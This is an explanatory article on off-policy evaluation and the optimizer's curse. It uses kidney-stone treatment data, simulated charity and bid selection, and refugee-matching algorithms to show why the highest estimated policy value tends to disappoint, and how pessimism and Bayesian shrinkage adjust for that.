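# The optimizer's curse and pessimism in choosing policies from logged data

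## What logged data can say about a policy nobody has tried

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would work, using records of what happened under a different rule. A hospital might use its files on past patients to estimate how a new rule would do before trying it on anyone, and a streaming service might do the same with its log of what it recommended and what people then played. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, name medicine, digital advertising and recommendation as areas where live experiments can be costly or unethical.

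The estimates are more likely to mislead when someone uses them to choose a policy, because the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. This is known as the optimizer's curse. The main remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimates where the logged data are sparse. How much lowering is reasonable depends on what the data can establish.

### A clinic with two operations

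A British study of kidney stones is about the right size for an example. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, followed patients who had open surgery and patients who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through the back. Treatment counted as a success if the stones were gone, or smaller than 2 mm, after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients and keyhole surgery in 289 of 350, so keyhole surgery looks better. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, splits the same patients by the size of their stones:

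| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery | Share given open surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stones, under 2 cm (357 patients) | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 24.4% |
| Large stones (343 patients) | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 76.7% |
| All (700 patients) | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 50.0% |

Open surgery had better results than keyhole surgery for both small and large kidney stones, but worse results overall. Glymour explains that doctors tended to use keyhole surgery for the small stones, which were easier to treat, and this raised its average.

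A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the situation is the stone's size and the action is the operation. A policy's *value* is the average outcome it would produce if the clinic used it. The 700 records are the *logged data*, and the *behaviour policy* is how the doctors chose operations when they produced those records. They used open surgery for about a quarter of small stones and three quarters of large ones. Because the clinic ran this policy, we can estimate its value directly from its success rate, which was 562 in 700, or 80.3%.

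The clinic never ran a policy of open surgery for everybody. The 78.0% success rate among patients who had open surgery is the wrong estimate for that policy, because three quarters of those patients had large stones, compared with only 49% of all patients.

### Reweighting the records, or predicting the missing ones

Importance weighting (also called inverse propensity weighting) uses only the records in which the logged action is one the new policy might have taken. It counts each of them more heavily the more rarely the behaviour policy took that action in that situation:

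$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the situation in record $i$, $a_i$ is the action and $r_i$ is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The new policy takes action $a_i$ with probability $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)$, and the behaviour policy takes it with probability $\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$. If the new policy is open surgery for everybody, every keyhole record gets weight zero. Each small-stone patient who had open surgery gets weight 357/87, or about 4.1, and so counts as roughly four patients. Each large-stone patient who had open surgery gets weight 343/263, or about 1.3. The 81 small-stone successes then count as 332.4 and the 192 large-stone successes as 250.4. Dividing their sum by the 700 patients gives an estimated success rate of 83.3%.

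Model-based evaluation, or the direct method, fills in the outcomes nobody saw. It fits a model $\hat q(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome of each action in each situation, and averages the predictions for whatever the new policy would do:

$$\hat V_{\text{model}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)$$

The simplest model here is the table itself. Small stones are 51% of the patients and large stones 49%, so the estimate is 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0%, which is 83.3% again. The two formulas give the same result whenever the model uses a separate average for every cell and the probabilities are counted from the same table. The estimate for giving everybody keyhole surgery is 77.9%, so the raw comparison ranked the two treatments in the wrong order. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reweights these counts by the share of each stone size and finds the same reversal.

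The two methods give different answers when there are too many situations for a table and the model has to generalise across them. Suppose the model ignores stone size. It then predicts 78.0% for every open operation, and therefore for the policy, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error. Weighting avoids this error if the probabilities are right, but its estimates can be extremely noisy. If only 3 of the 357 small-stone patients had received open surgery, each would carry a weight of 119, and one patient's outcome would move the estimate for the whole clinic by 17 percentage points. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) combines the two methods by adding a weighted correction from the matching records to the model's prediction, which gives an accurate estimate if either the model or the probabilities are accurate.

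The amount of noise in a weighted estimate depends on how the log was collected. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 possible recommendations and a new policy that spreads its choices over the best ten. A thousand records concentrated on the ten items that looked best produced a weighted estimate as accurate as one from 100,000 records of recommendations chosen uniformly at random.

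The problem gets much worse when decisions come in sequence, because a record's weight is then the product of the ratios at every step. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon. If the logged actions came from coin flips between two options and the new policy is deterministic, each matching step doubles the weight. After 20 steps, only about one record in a million still matches, and its weight is about a million.

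Both methods also assume that the log records everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. The log includes stone size, but if surgeons also steered frail patients away from open surgery without recording frailty, then 83.3% is too high, and neither formula would reveal it. The clinic also can't check the estimate the way it would check a forecast. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, point out that a held-out test set directly measures a prediction model's accuracy but not a policy's value, because where the policy would choose a different treatment from the doctors, the outcome of that treatment was never observed.

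### An empty cell

The *support* of the logged data is the set of situations and actions that occur in it often enough to estimate. The formal condition for weighting, given in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020), requires that in each situation the behaviour policy have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

If the surgeons had sent all 357 small-stone patients to keyhole surgery, with the same 86.7% success, the data would contain no open surgeries on small stones. Weighting can only adjust recorded cases, so the sum would omit those patients, and the estimate for "open surgery for everybody" would fall from 83.3% to 35.8%. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this error equals the expected reward on the unsupported actions, here 0.51 × 93.1%, or 47.5 percentage points.

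This apparent caution is an accident of the scoring. If we record a success as 0 and a failure as −1, the omitted cases count as successes, and the same formula on the same records implies a success rate of 86.8%. Sachdeva and colleagues use rewards of this kind to show that the error can distort the choice of policy as well as the estimate of its value. A bad policy worth −0.7 can receive the same estimate as a good one worth −0.1 if it takes unsupported actions 60% of the time, and no amount of data from the same behaviour policy will separate them.

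A model still gives a number for the empty cell, but that number comes from the model's form. One model might assume that open surgery adds the same 4.3 percentage points to the success rate for small stones as for large ones, which puts the missing cell at 90.9%. Another might assume that open surgery succeeds 73.0% of the time whatever the stone's size. Both fit the three remaining cells perfectly. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) describes a model in this position as "essentially 'guessing' outcomes for patients unlike anyone seen before". It also notes that a combination can be missing by chance when a sample is small or a subgroup rare, even though doctors would sometimes have chosen it.

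The records do establish a range for the policy's success rate, from 35.8% if open surgery fails on every small stone to 86.8% if it always succeeds on them. Weighting gave these same two figures under the two scorings. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) narrows ranges like this by assuming that expected outcomes change only gradually between similar cases. The narrower range is only as reliable as that assumption.

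Empty cells are common in practice. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, observe that large commercial ranking systems often show each kind of user one fixed ranking. In their toy example, three items have six possible orderings, the log contains only one of them, and the new policy would show that one a tenth of the time. The weight is undefined for the other five. They get around this by using the randomness in users' clicks, which vary even when the ranking doesn't.

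### Evaluating, selecting and learning

So far we have assumed that the policy was fixed before anyone looked at the data. The same formulas have at least two other uses, and a method that is sound for one use can fail for another.

Evaluating means estimating the value of one given policy. With full support and correct probabilities, the weighted estimate may be too high or too low in any one case, but it is right on average.

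Selection means choosing a policy from a list. With two operations and two sizes of stone, there are four deterministic policies, and their estimated success rates are 83.3% (open surgery for all), 81.2% (open for small stones, keyhole for large), 80.0% (the reverse) and 77.9% (keyhole for all). The highest and lowest differ by 5.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.4, so the order could easily be wrong. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) calls selection "related to but subtly different from" evaluation, partly because success is measured differently. Somebody shortlisting recommendation policies for a live trial may want the shortlist to include the best one, or may only want low *regret*, the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the one chosen. Accurate estimates of each policy's value don't guarantee either, and Yang and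 colleagues found that ranking policies by a cautious lower bound did not always reduce regret.

Selection also has its own biases. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) benchmarks rules for deciding who gets a limited number of treatments. Its main experiments gave each candidate rule a log generated from that rule's own scores. This setup is unsuitable for testing selection, because a real organisation has one history and must judge every candidate against it. Choosing by weighted estimates favoured the rule that was easiest to evaluate. On one list of candidates, the method picked that rule about 1.8 times as often as it was truly best, and on a more competitive list, up to 2.8 times as often.

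Learning means searching a class of policies for the one with the highest estimate. The clinic has four candidate policies, but with thirty kinds of patient it would have over a billion, and a neural network can represent far more than anyone could list. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) deliberately leaves learning out because a search returns a single optimised answer, and the aim was to compare a portfolio of policies fixed in advance.

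Searching for the best policy also tends to favor choices where the model is wrong. Bastani and colleagues construct a case with a single dose between 0 and 1, where the true outcome climbs steadily to its maximum at some high dose, then drops to zero at the full dose. If the maximum is 1, at a dose of 0.99, a straight line through the origin fitted to unlimited data spread evenly over all doses has an average squared error of only about 0.003. Yet the line makes the full dose look best, predicting 0.995 where the true outcome is 0. Fitting a second line to fresh data for the evaluation doesn't help, because the second line is wrong in the same place. Weighting works better here. Jiang and Xie describe the standard routine of learning a policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on a part held back. This keeps the search from inflating the final estimate, though it can't improve a poor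 choice.

The alternative is to change the rule for selecting a policy. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) distinguishes a greedy learner, which selects the policy with the largest $\hat V(\pi)$, from a pessimistic one, which selects the policy with the largest $\hat V(\pi)-\text{pen}(\pi)$. The penalty $\text{pen}(\pi)$ grows with the uncertainty of the estimate.

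In the clinic, pessimism need not rule out improvement. Open surgery for everybody beats the doctors' actual practice by an estimated three percentage points, and although nobody had tried that policy, every action in it is on record. But Charig and colleagues also followed 328 patients who had shock-wave treatment from outside the body. It succeeded in 301 of them (92%) and was the cheapest of the treatments, although that raw success rate may be inflated by easy stones, as the rate for keyhole surgery was. If those patients were missing from the records, shock-wave treatment would be an unsupported action for every kind of stone, and a clinic that penalised such actions heavily enough would keep operating. Sachdeva and colleagues note the same drawback in the strictest version of the remedy, which bars unsupported actions outright. If the best action in some situation is missing from the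 log, no permitted policy can take it there, even when the log is full of similar actions in similar situations.

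## Three options of equal value: why the highest estimate disappoints

The policy of open surgery for everybody had an estimated success rate of 83.3%, the highest of the clinic's four estimates. Being the highest is a reason to expect the true rate to be somewhat lower, even if nothing is wrong with the records or the formula. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and explained it with an example in which the estimates differ only because of noise.

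Three options are each worth zero. An analyst estimates each one's value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that over many repetitions of the study, the estimates for any one option would average to its true value. The analyst then recommends the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times, the recommended option looks better than it is. The average *disappointment*, the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value, is 0.85 standard deviations.

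If the analyst had picked one of the three options at random, the average disappointment would have been zero. The bias comes from picking the one with the highest estimate.

The idea predates the name "optimizer's curse". *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on an apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects, and Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprises" in 1984. Many authors call the effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize.

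### The proof, and what makes the gap larger or smaller

The errors don't have to be normal or independent. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any number of options. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ for its estimate. Let $c$ be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$V_c-\mu_c\;\ge\;V_b-\mu_b$$

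because $V_c$ is at least as high as $V_b$ (otherwise we would have chosen $b$) and $\mu_c$ is no higher than $\mu_b$. The estimate of the best option is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so its average can't be negative. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, show that it is strictly positive whenever there is some chance of choosing the wrong option.

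With more candidates, the highest estimate is likely to contain a larger error. If $F(v)$ is the chance that one estimate falls below $v$, the chance that all $n$ independent estimates do is $F(v)^n$. For options of equal value and normal errors, this gives:

| Number of options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
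| 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 3.0 |

The expected overestimate grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of $n$. Going from 100 candidates to 500 adds only half a standard deviation. But if 500 policies are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent, the highest estimate will on average be about three standard deviations too high.

Usually the errors are not independent. Smith and Winkler mention a company comparing ways to develop an oil field, where every estimate depends on the same guess about how much oil is there. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher one overstates the value by half a unit on average. If the errors always match, the overstatement averages zero, because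 a shared error gives neither option an advantage, though both estimates may still be badly wrong. If the errors are normally distributed, a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair multiplies the disappointment by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so with three options and a correlation of 0.75 it falls from 0.85 to 0.42.

Policies evaluated on the same log have much in common. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses a case of this kind in his July 2026 post *The optimizer's curse*, which compares Smith and Winkler's work with a paper that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu published independently in 2007. Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options, while Gelman's paper is about making many choices between two options, one for each group of cases, and estimating the value of the whole set of choices. A treatment policy is also a set of choices, one for each group of cases.

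Suppose a clinic has thirty equally common kinds of patient and two treatments that are equally good for all of them. Choosing the treatment with the higher estimate for each kind overstates the success rate by an average of 0.56 standard deviations. Averaging over the thirty kinds doesn't change this bias, but it makes the random error in the policy's estimated value about 5.5 times smaller, so the bias is 3.1 of the policy's standard errors. There are over a billion policies that assign one of the two treatments to each kind of patient. If their errors were independent, the highest estimate would be about six standard errors too high. Because the policies overlap, the overestimate is about half that.

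### Disappointment and regret

Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal value. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, again with a standard deviation of one for each estimate. They originally reported an expected disappointment of 0.22. After a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out a mistake, Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the figure to 0.54. For options two units apart, it raised the figure from 0.05 to 0.21. The original paper correctly gave the chance of choosing the best option as 0.73 for options one unit apart. The old disappointment figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

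The correction attributes the wrong numbers to an error in the simulation model but doesn't describe the error. The simulation appears to have subtracted the true value of the best option instead of the true value of the chosen one. When the options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22, and subtracting the best option's value of 1 gives the published 0.22. But the analyst picks the middle option about 22% of the time and the worst about 5% of the time, so the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average. The average disappointment is therefore 1.22 − 0.68 = 0.54.

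The remaining 0.32 is the average regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, state the relationship as an identity:

$$\underbrace{V_c-\mu_c}_{\text{disappointment}}=\underbrace{V_c-\mu_b}_{\text{overestimate of the best}}+\underbrace{\mu_b-\mu_c}_{\text{regret}}$$

Disappointment and regret can easily occur separately. When all three options are worth zero, the analyst is disappointed by 0.85 on average but has nothing to regret, since no other choice would have done better. A manager who subtracts ten from every estimate will be pleasantly surprised by the results but will make the same choices, so any regret is unchanged. Ben-Haim uses "regret" to mean disappointment, so readers may need to check which one an author means.

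Evaluating the chosen option on held-back data corrects the forecast for chance errors, but not for errors from a wrong model, such as the straight line that Bastani and colleagues fitted to doses. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) point out in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* that the held-back data then can't help make the decision. Cross-fitting reduces this waste by using each part of the data in turn for choosing and for evaluating.

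Berman and colleagues compared such methods in simulated experiments with two treatments. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. But picking the treatment with the highest raw average from all the data gave the lowest regret at every effect size where the choice mattered. They also warn that a correction can add so much noise to an estimate that a manager can no longer tell whether the new treatment beats the old one, and drops a real improvement. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses that problem during the search, by looking for policies with both a high estimated value and a good chance of later showing a statistically significant improvement.

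So the optimizer's curse is not in itself an argument against choosing the option with the highest estimate. Gelman says the same: the trouble is an over-optimistic forecast of what the choices will bring, and the choices themselves may be fine. There is even a guarantee. If every estimate is within $e$ of the truth, choosing the highest costs at most $2e$ in regret:

$$\mu_b\;\le\;V_b+e\;\le\;V_c+e\;\le\;\mu_c+2e$$

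The loss can reach this limit. If an option worth 10 and another worth 8 are both estimated at 9, each estimate is off by 1, and a tie-break can select the option worth 8, which is 2 less than the best available.

Because $e$ has to cover every candidate on the list, a single very poor estimate makes the guarantee nearly useless, even if the other 499 are excellent.

### Noisier options win too often

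*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, simulates a charity evaluator with this problem choosing among 30 programmes. The number of lives each programme saves per million dollars comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 100, so some programmes do harm. The estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. But it belonged to the best programme slightly more than half the time, and otherwise usually to one of the top three. Someone who wanted to save the most lives should still have picked the programme with the top estimate.

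In the next simulation, 15 of the 30 programmes were "speculative". They were as good on average as the others, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. A speculative programme now had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and about 70% of the time the evaluator chose wrongly between the best-looking speculative programme and the best-looking ordinary one. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

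Errors of this size are as likely to be negative as positive, but the negative ones have little effect on the choice because they take a speculative programme out of contention, whereas a large positive error moves it to the top of the list. In off-policy evaluation, the noisiest estimates tend to belong to the policies that differ most from what people did before, since few records match them. Ranking candidates by raw estimates therefore tends to favour unusual policies simply because their estimates are noisier.

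If the evaluator can't tell which programmes are speculative, a programme with a higher estimate can have a lower expected true value. With titotal's numbers and an even mix of the two kinds, a programme with an estimate of 200 lives has an expected true value of about 85. At an estimate of 300, the expected value is about 81, because a figure that high probably comes from a speculative programme. *A normative theory of luck* describes a related 2012 result by Denrell and Liu, in which the most successful people can be less able than those just below them because exceptional success tends to occur where early luck compounds.

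### Correcting an estimate for its noise

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what we would have expected beforehand, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose that before the study, we think the true value $\mu$ is normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $t$. This is the *prior*. The estimate $V$ has an error with standard deviation $s$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value given the estimate is proportional to the prior probability times the probability of seeing that estimate:

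$$p(\mu\mid V)\;\propto\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2t^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(V-\mu)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

This is another normal distribution, and its mean is where the product peaks. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $(\mu-m)/t^2=(V-\mu)/s^2$. Solving for $\mu$ gives the corrected value:

$$\hat\mu=m+\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,(V-m)$$

The fraction is how much of the estimate's distance from the prior mean we keep. It is close to one when the error is small compared with the real differences between options, and close to zero when the error is much larger. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the prior mean *shrinkage*.

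Suppose the prior mean is 8 and $t=3$. Option A has an estimate of 10 with $s=1$, and option B has an estimate of 12 with $s=6$. For A the fraction is 9/(9+1), or 0.9, so the corrected value is 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.8. For B it is 9/(9+36), or 0.2, so the corrected value is 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. B would need an estimate of 17 to match A's corrected value. A is therefore the better choice, although there is about a 36% chance that B is actually the better option if the two are independent.

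If all the options have the same prior and the same $s$, they all shrink by the same fraction, which lowers the forecast without changing the order. This is why the top estimate was still the best choice in titotal's first simulation. In the second, the correction kept 80% of each ordinary estimate and 20% of each speculative one. The evaluator then chose an ordinary programme 90% of the time and was right 75% of the time.

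The correction also removes the expected disappointment. Raw estimates are unbiased in the sense that, for a fixed true value, they average out to that value over repeated studies. But a decision maker has only one set of estimates and doesn't know the true values. The corrected value is the average true value given those estimates. Choosing the option with the highest corrected value introduces no bias, because the choice depends only on the estimates, which the correction already takes into account. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove this for distributions of any shape. The same choice also has the lowest expected regret. Both results assume that the prior and the error sizes are right.

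### Where the prior comes from

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied records of 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014. Each bid is an estimate of what the work will cost, and the department chose the lowest bid 86% of the time. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion, and the final bills totaled $27.65 billion. They attribute only about 24% of the $2.77 billion overrun to bids that were too low in general, and the rest to selecting low bids.

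To find this out, they had to account for the contractors who lost, whose final costs nobody saw. In one of their simulations, general over-optimism caused 44% of the disappointment, but an ordinary regression on the winners alone attributed 100% to it. An organisation that studies only the projects it went ahead with can easily conclude that its forecasters are biased, when much of the disappointment comes from how it picks projects.

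The prior can also be estimated from the current set of options, a method called *empirical Bayes*. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is about $t^2+s^2$, so anyone who knows $s$ can subtract $s^2$ to estimate $t^2$. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) describes a version in which each experiment has its own error size, and notes that it depends on treating all the true effects as draws from one distribution, an assumption that often fails in practice. For example, a company that pools tests of button colours with tests of prices will learn a prior that fits neither kind of test.

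The form of the prior matters too. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) applied a flexible method to 61 online experiments. The method shrank two large effects so heavily that their ranks changed, but it barely shrank the four largest, because the fitted prior had given each of them its own lump of probability. That may well be right if the four were real breakthroughs, but it means that each extreme estimate was used partly as evidence for its own plausibility.

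For many decisions there is no such data. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward", and one commenter replied that it wasn't obvious what prior to use. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that nobody can build a prior from past results for most charitable programmes, because most have never been rigorously evaluated and many are new. Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". On this view, the Bayesian solution replaces a hard question with one at least as hard.

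The example of A and B supports the objection, since changing the prior can change which option ranks first. With a prior mean of 9.5 instead of 8, B is slightly ahead, at 10.0 to 9.95. Keeping the mean at 8 and raising $t$ from 3 to 6 also puts B first. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by that much. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* acknowledges that GiveWell doesn't know whether its adjustments for the curse are correct, because checking them would require true values that GiveWell typically never observes.

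Still, taking estimates at face value also assumes a prior. As $t$ grows, the fraction approaches one and the corrected value approaches the raw estimate, so using the raw estimate amounts to assuming that the true values could be almost anything. A figure ten times higher than any previous result would then need no extra evidence. Few people believe that about charities or medical treatments. A rough prior is probably better, and the analyst can work out how much it would have to change to alter the decision. If a small change is enough, as with A and B, the data haven't settled which option to choose.

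The prior matters most for an option with no data. As $s$ grows, the fraction approaches zero and the corrected value approaches the prior mean, regardless of the model's estimate. A clinic with no records of shock-wave treatment would therefore assign it the value it expects of new kidney-stone treatments in general. If that value were higher than the corrected values of both operations, the untried treatment would rank first under shrinkage, whereas ranking by a lower confidence bound would penalize it for the lack of data.

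## Refugee matching: large predicted gains where none exist

Resettlement agencies in the United States choose the city where each newly arrived refugee will live. They place some refugees near relatives already in the country, and can place the others, called free cases, wherever they have room. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed an algorithm for these placements in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), and Ahani, Andersson and colleagues built a similar tool for a US agency in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (2021). Here a policy assigns each refugee to a city, and its value is the share of refugees who find work, which US agencies usually record after 90 days.

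The 2018 algorithm fits a separate model to each city's records and predicts every new arrival's chance of finding work there. It combines the predictions for each family, then looks for the placement with the highest predicted total within each city's capacity. Because each city takes a fixed number of people, the algorithm can't send everyone to the city with the most jobs. It can only gain from differences in which people do well in which cities, for example by placing French speakers in French-speaking regions.

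Both teams tested their algorithms on past arrivals left out of the training data. They added up the model's predictions for the new placements and compared the total with the number of people who had actually found work. In the 2018 study, this comparison suggested that employment would rise from 34% to 47% in the United States and from 15% to 26% in Switzerland. Across the two papers, the predicted relative gains ranged from 22% to 75%. But the same model had chosen the placements and predicted the gains.

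### A simulation in which placement makes no difference

Bastani and colleagues checked what this kind of evaluation reports when there is nothing to gain. They simulated refugees whose chance of finding work is the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the city:

$$P(\text{employed})=\tfrac12 f_{\text{person}}(x)+\tfrac12 f_{\text{city}}(t)$$

Suppose Amina's number is 0.6 and Bilal's is 0.2, and the two cities have 0.5 and 0.1. If Amina goes to the better city, her chance of finding a job is 55% and Bilal's is 15%. If Bilal goes there instead, each has a 35% chance. The expected number of jobs is 0.7 either way. The same holds for any number of people, so when every city is full, no placement can produce more expected jobs than a random one.

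The rest of the simulation resembled the 2018 US study. The simulated refugees had the published mix of ages, nationalities and education levels, and arrived in 43 cities in the published proportions. The algorithm trained on 33,000 of them and placed 1,000 free cases. The simulation repeated the placement with 250 different groups.

The standard evaluation showed gains of about 60% with gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in 2018, when the true gain was zero. The model had passed the usual checks on held-out refugees, including calibration, which means that of the people given a 30% chance of finding work, about 30% did. The false gains were smaller with two other types of model, a penalised logistic regression like the one in the 2021 study and "honest" random forests, which use separate records to build each decision tree and to calculate its predictions. This ranking is not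 reliable, because these two types had the larger bias under other settings of the simulation.

The 2021 study also included a bootstrap check, which drew new training sets from the original records with replacement, fitted a model to each, and used these models to evaluate the same placement. The estimated gains were all positive and close together, which looked reassuring. Bastani and colleagues did the same with 250 resampled training sets. For penalised regression, the false gain was even larger than before. For boosted trees, it was smaller but still large. For honest forests, it mostly disappeared, although in other versions of the simulation the errors were sizable in both directions. Resampling reuses the original records, so the new models tend to repeat the errors of the model used to choose the placement.

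Importance weighting was right on average for all three types of model, but individual estimates varied too widely to be useful because they relied on the few refugees who had already gone to the city the algorithm chose for them. If the 43 cities were equally large, that would be only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees. With an employment rate of 34%, an estimate from 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a real gain as large as the one predicted in 2018 could easily go undetected.

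Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem. About 30,000 records are enough to train a model that looks accurate, but too few to refute its predictions convincingly with weighting.

### Separate data remove noise but not bias

A short formula shows why a second model, trained on different people, corrects the forecast for chance errors but not for a wrong model. Let $q(x,t)$ be the true chance that person $x$ finds work in city $t$, and let $R(x,t)=\hat q(x,t)-q(x,t)$ be the error in the evaluating model's prediction. Then the expected estimate is

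$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{model}}(\pi)]=V(\pi)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\pi(t\mid X)\,R(X,t)\Big]$$

If the errors are pure chance, the second model's errors are unrelated to where the policy sends people, and the last term averages zero. Smith and Winkler studied this case. But if both models overrate the same combinations of person and city, the first model's errors lead the policy to choose those combinations, and the second model's errors then inflate the policy's estimated gain. Even the most thorough version, with four separate samples for training the first model, choosing the policy, training the second model and evaluating, doesn't remove this bias.

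The straight line fitted to doses, from the first section, shows how a model's form can cause it. Suppose the outcome rises steadily from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at dose 0.9, then falls back to 0 at dose 1. The data are unlimited, free of noise and spread evenly over all doses. The best-fitting line through the origin has slope

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\,f(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]}=\frac{0.27+0.0467}{1/3}=0.95$$

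where 0.27 comes from doses up to 0.9 and 0.0467 from the rest. The line keeps rising, so the recommended dose is 1. The predicted outcome there is 0.95 and the true outcome is 0. A dose of 0.9 would have given 1.

The line's mean squared error is about 0.03, and about four fifths of it comes from the top tenth of the doses. The error is small when averaged over all doses, but the policy uses only the dose where it is largest.

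The line explains only about 61% of the variation in outcomes, so an error of 0.03 is less impressive than it sounds. But with the peak at 0.99, as in the first section, the line explains 96%. A sudden collapse at the highest dose may be unusual in practice, but with dozens of cities and many kinds of refugee, a model can get many more cases wrong.

A more flexible model might seem to solve the problem, because it can represent the true pattern. But flexible models need *regularisation*, a penalty or restriction that stops them from fitting noise, and this can also cause bias. Bastani and colleagues show this with two cities, A and B, and a single personal characteristic $x$, which averages zero. The true outcome is $x$ in both cities, so placement makes no difference. The model allows the effect of $x$ to differ between them:

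$$\hat q(x,t)=\beta_1t+\beta_2x+\beta_3tx,\qquad t=0\text{ for A},\;t=1\text{ for B}$$

The correct coefficients are 0, 1 and 0, so the model can represent the truth exactly. But almost everyone in the records went to B, where $tx$ is the same as $x$. The data therefore show clearly that $\beta_2+\beta_3=1$, but give little information about how to divide the total between the two coefficients. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 1 if the whole effect is on one coefficient and ¼ + ¼ = ½ if it is split equally. Ridge regression therefore splits the effect equally.

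The fitted model now predicts $x$ in city B and $x/2$ in city A. For someone with $x=-1$, the prediction is −1 in B and −0.5 in A, so the policy sends that person to A, where the true outcome is still −1. People with positive $x$ go to B, where the predictions are right. With $x$ normally distributed, the average predicted gain is about 0.2, but the true gain is zero. A second model trained on different people would have the same gap between the two cities' coefficients.

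If a fixed share of people went to A, enough data would correct the mistake. The formal result therefore assumes that A's share shrinks as the data grow. The prediction error then approaches zero, but the false gain does not.

The penalty pulls coefficients towards zero, but this does not make the policy cautious. City A has few records, and the penalty raises its estimates for the people with the worst prospects. A pessimistic method would lower the estimates for A.

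### How often researchers rely on the model

Bastani and colleagues also looked at how common this kind of evaluation is. They searched *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 and found 875 papers with relevant keywords. A language model narrowed these to 111 from their titles and abstracts, and the researchers read those in full. In 55 of them, the authors estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision, and reported the improvement.

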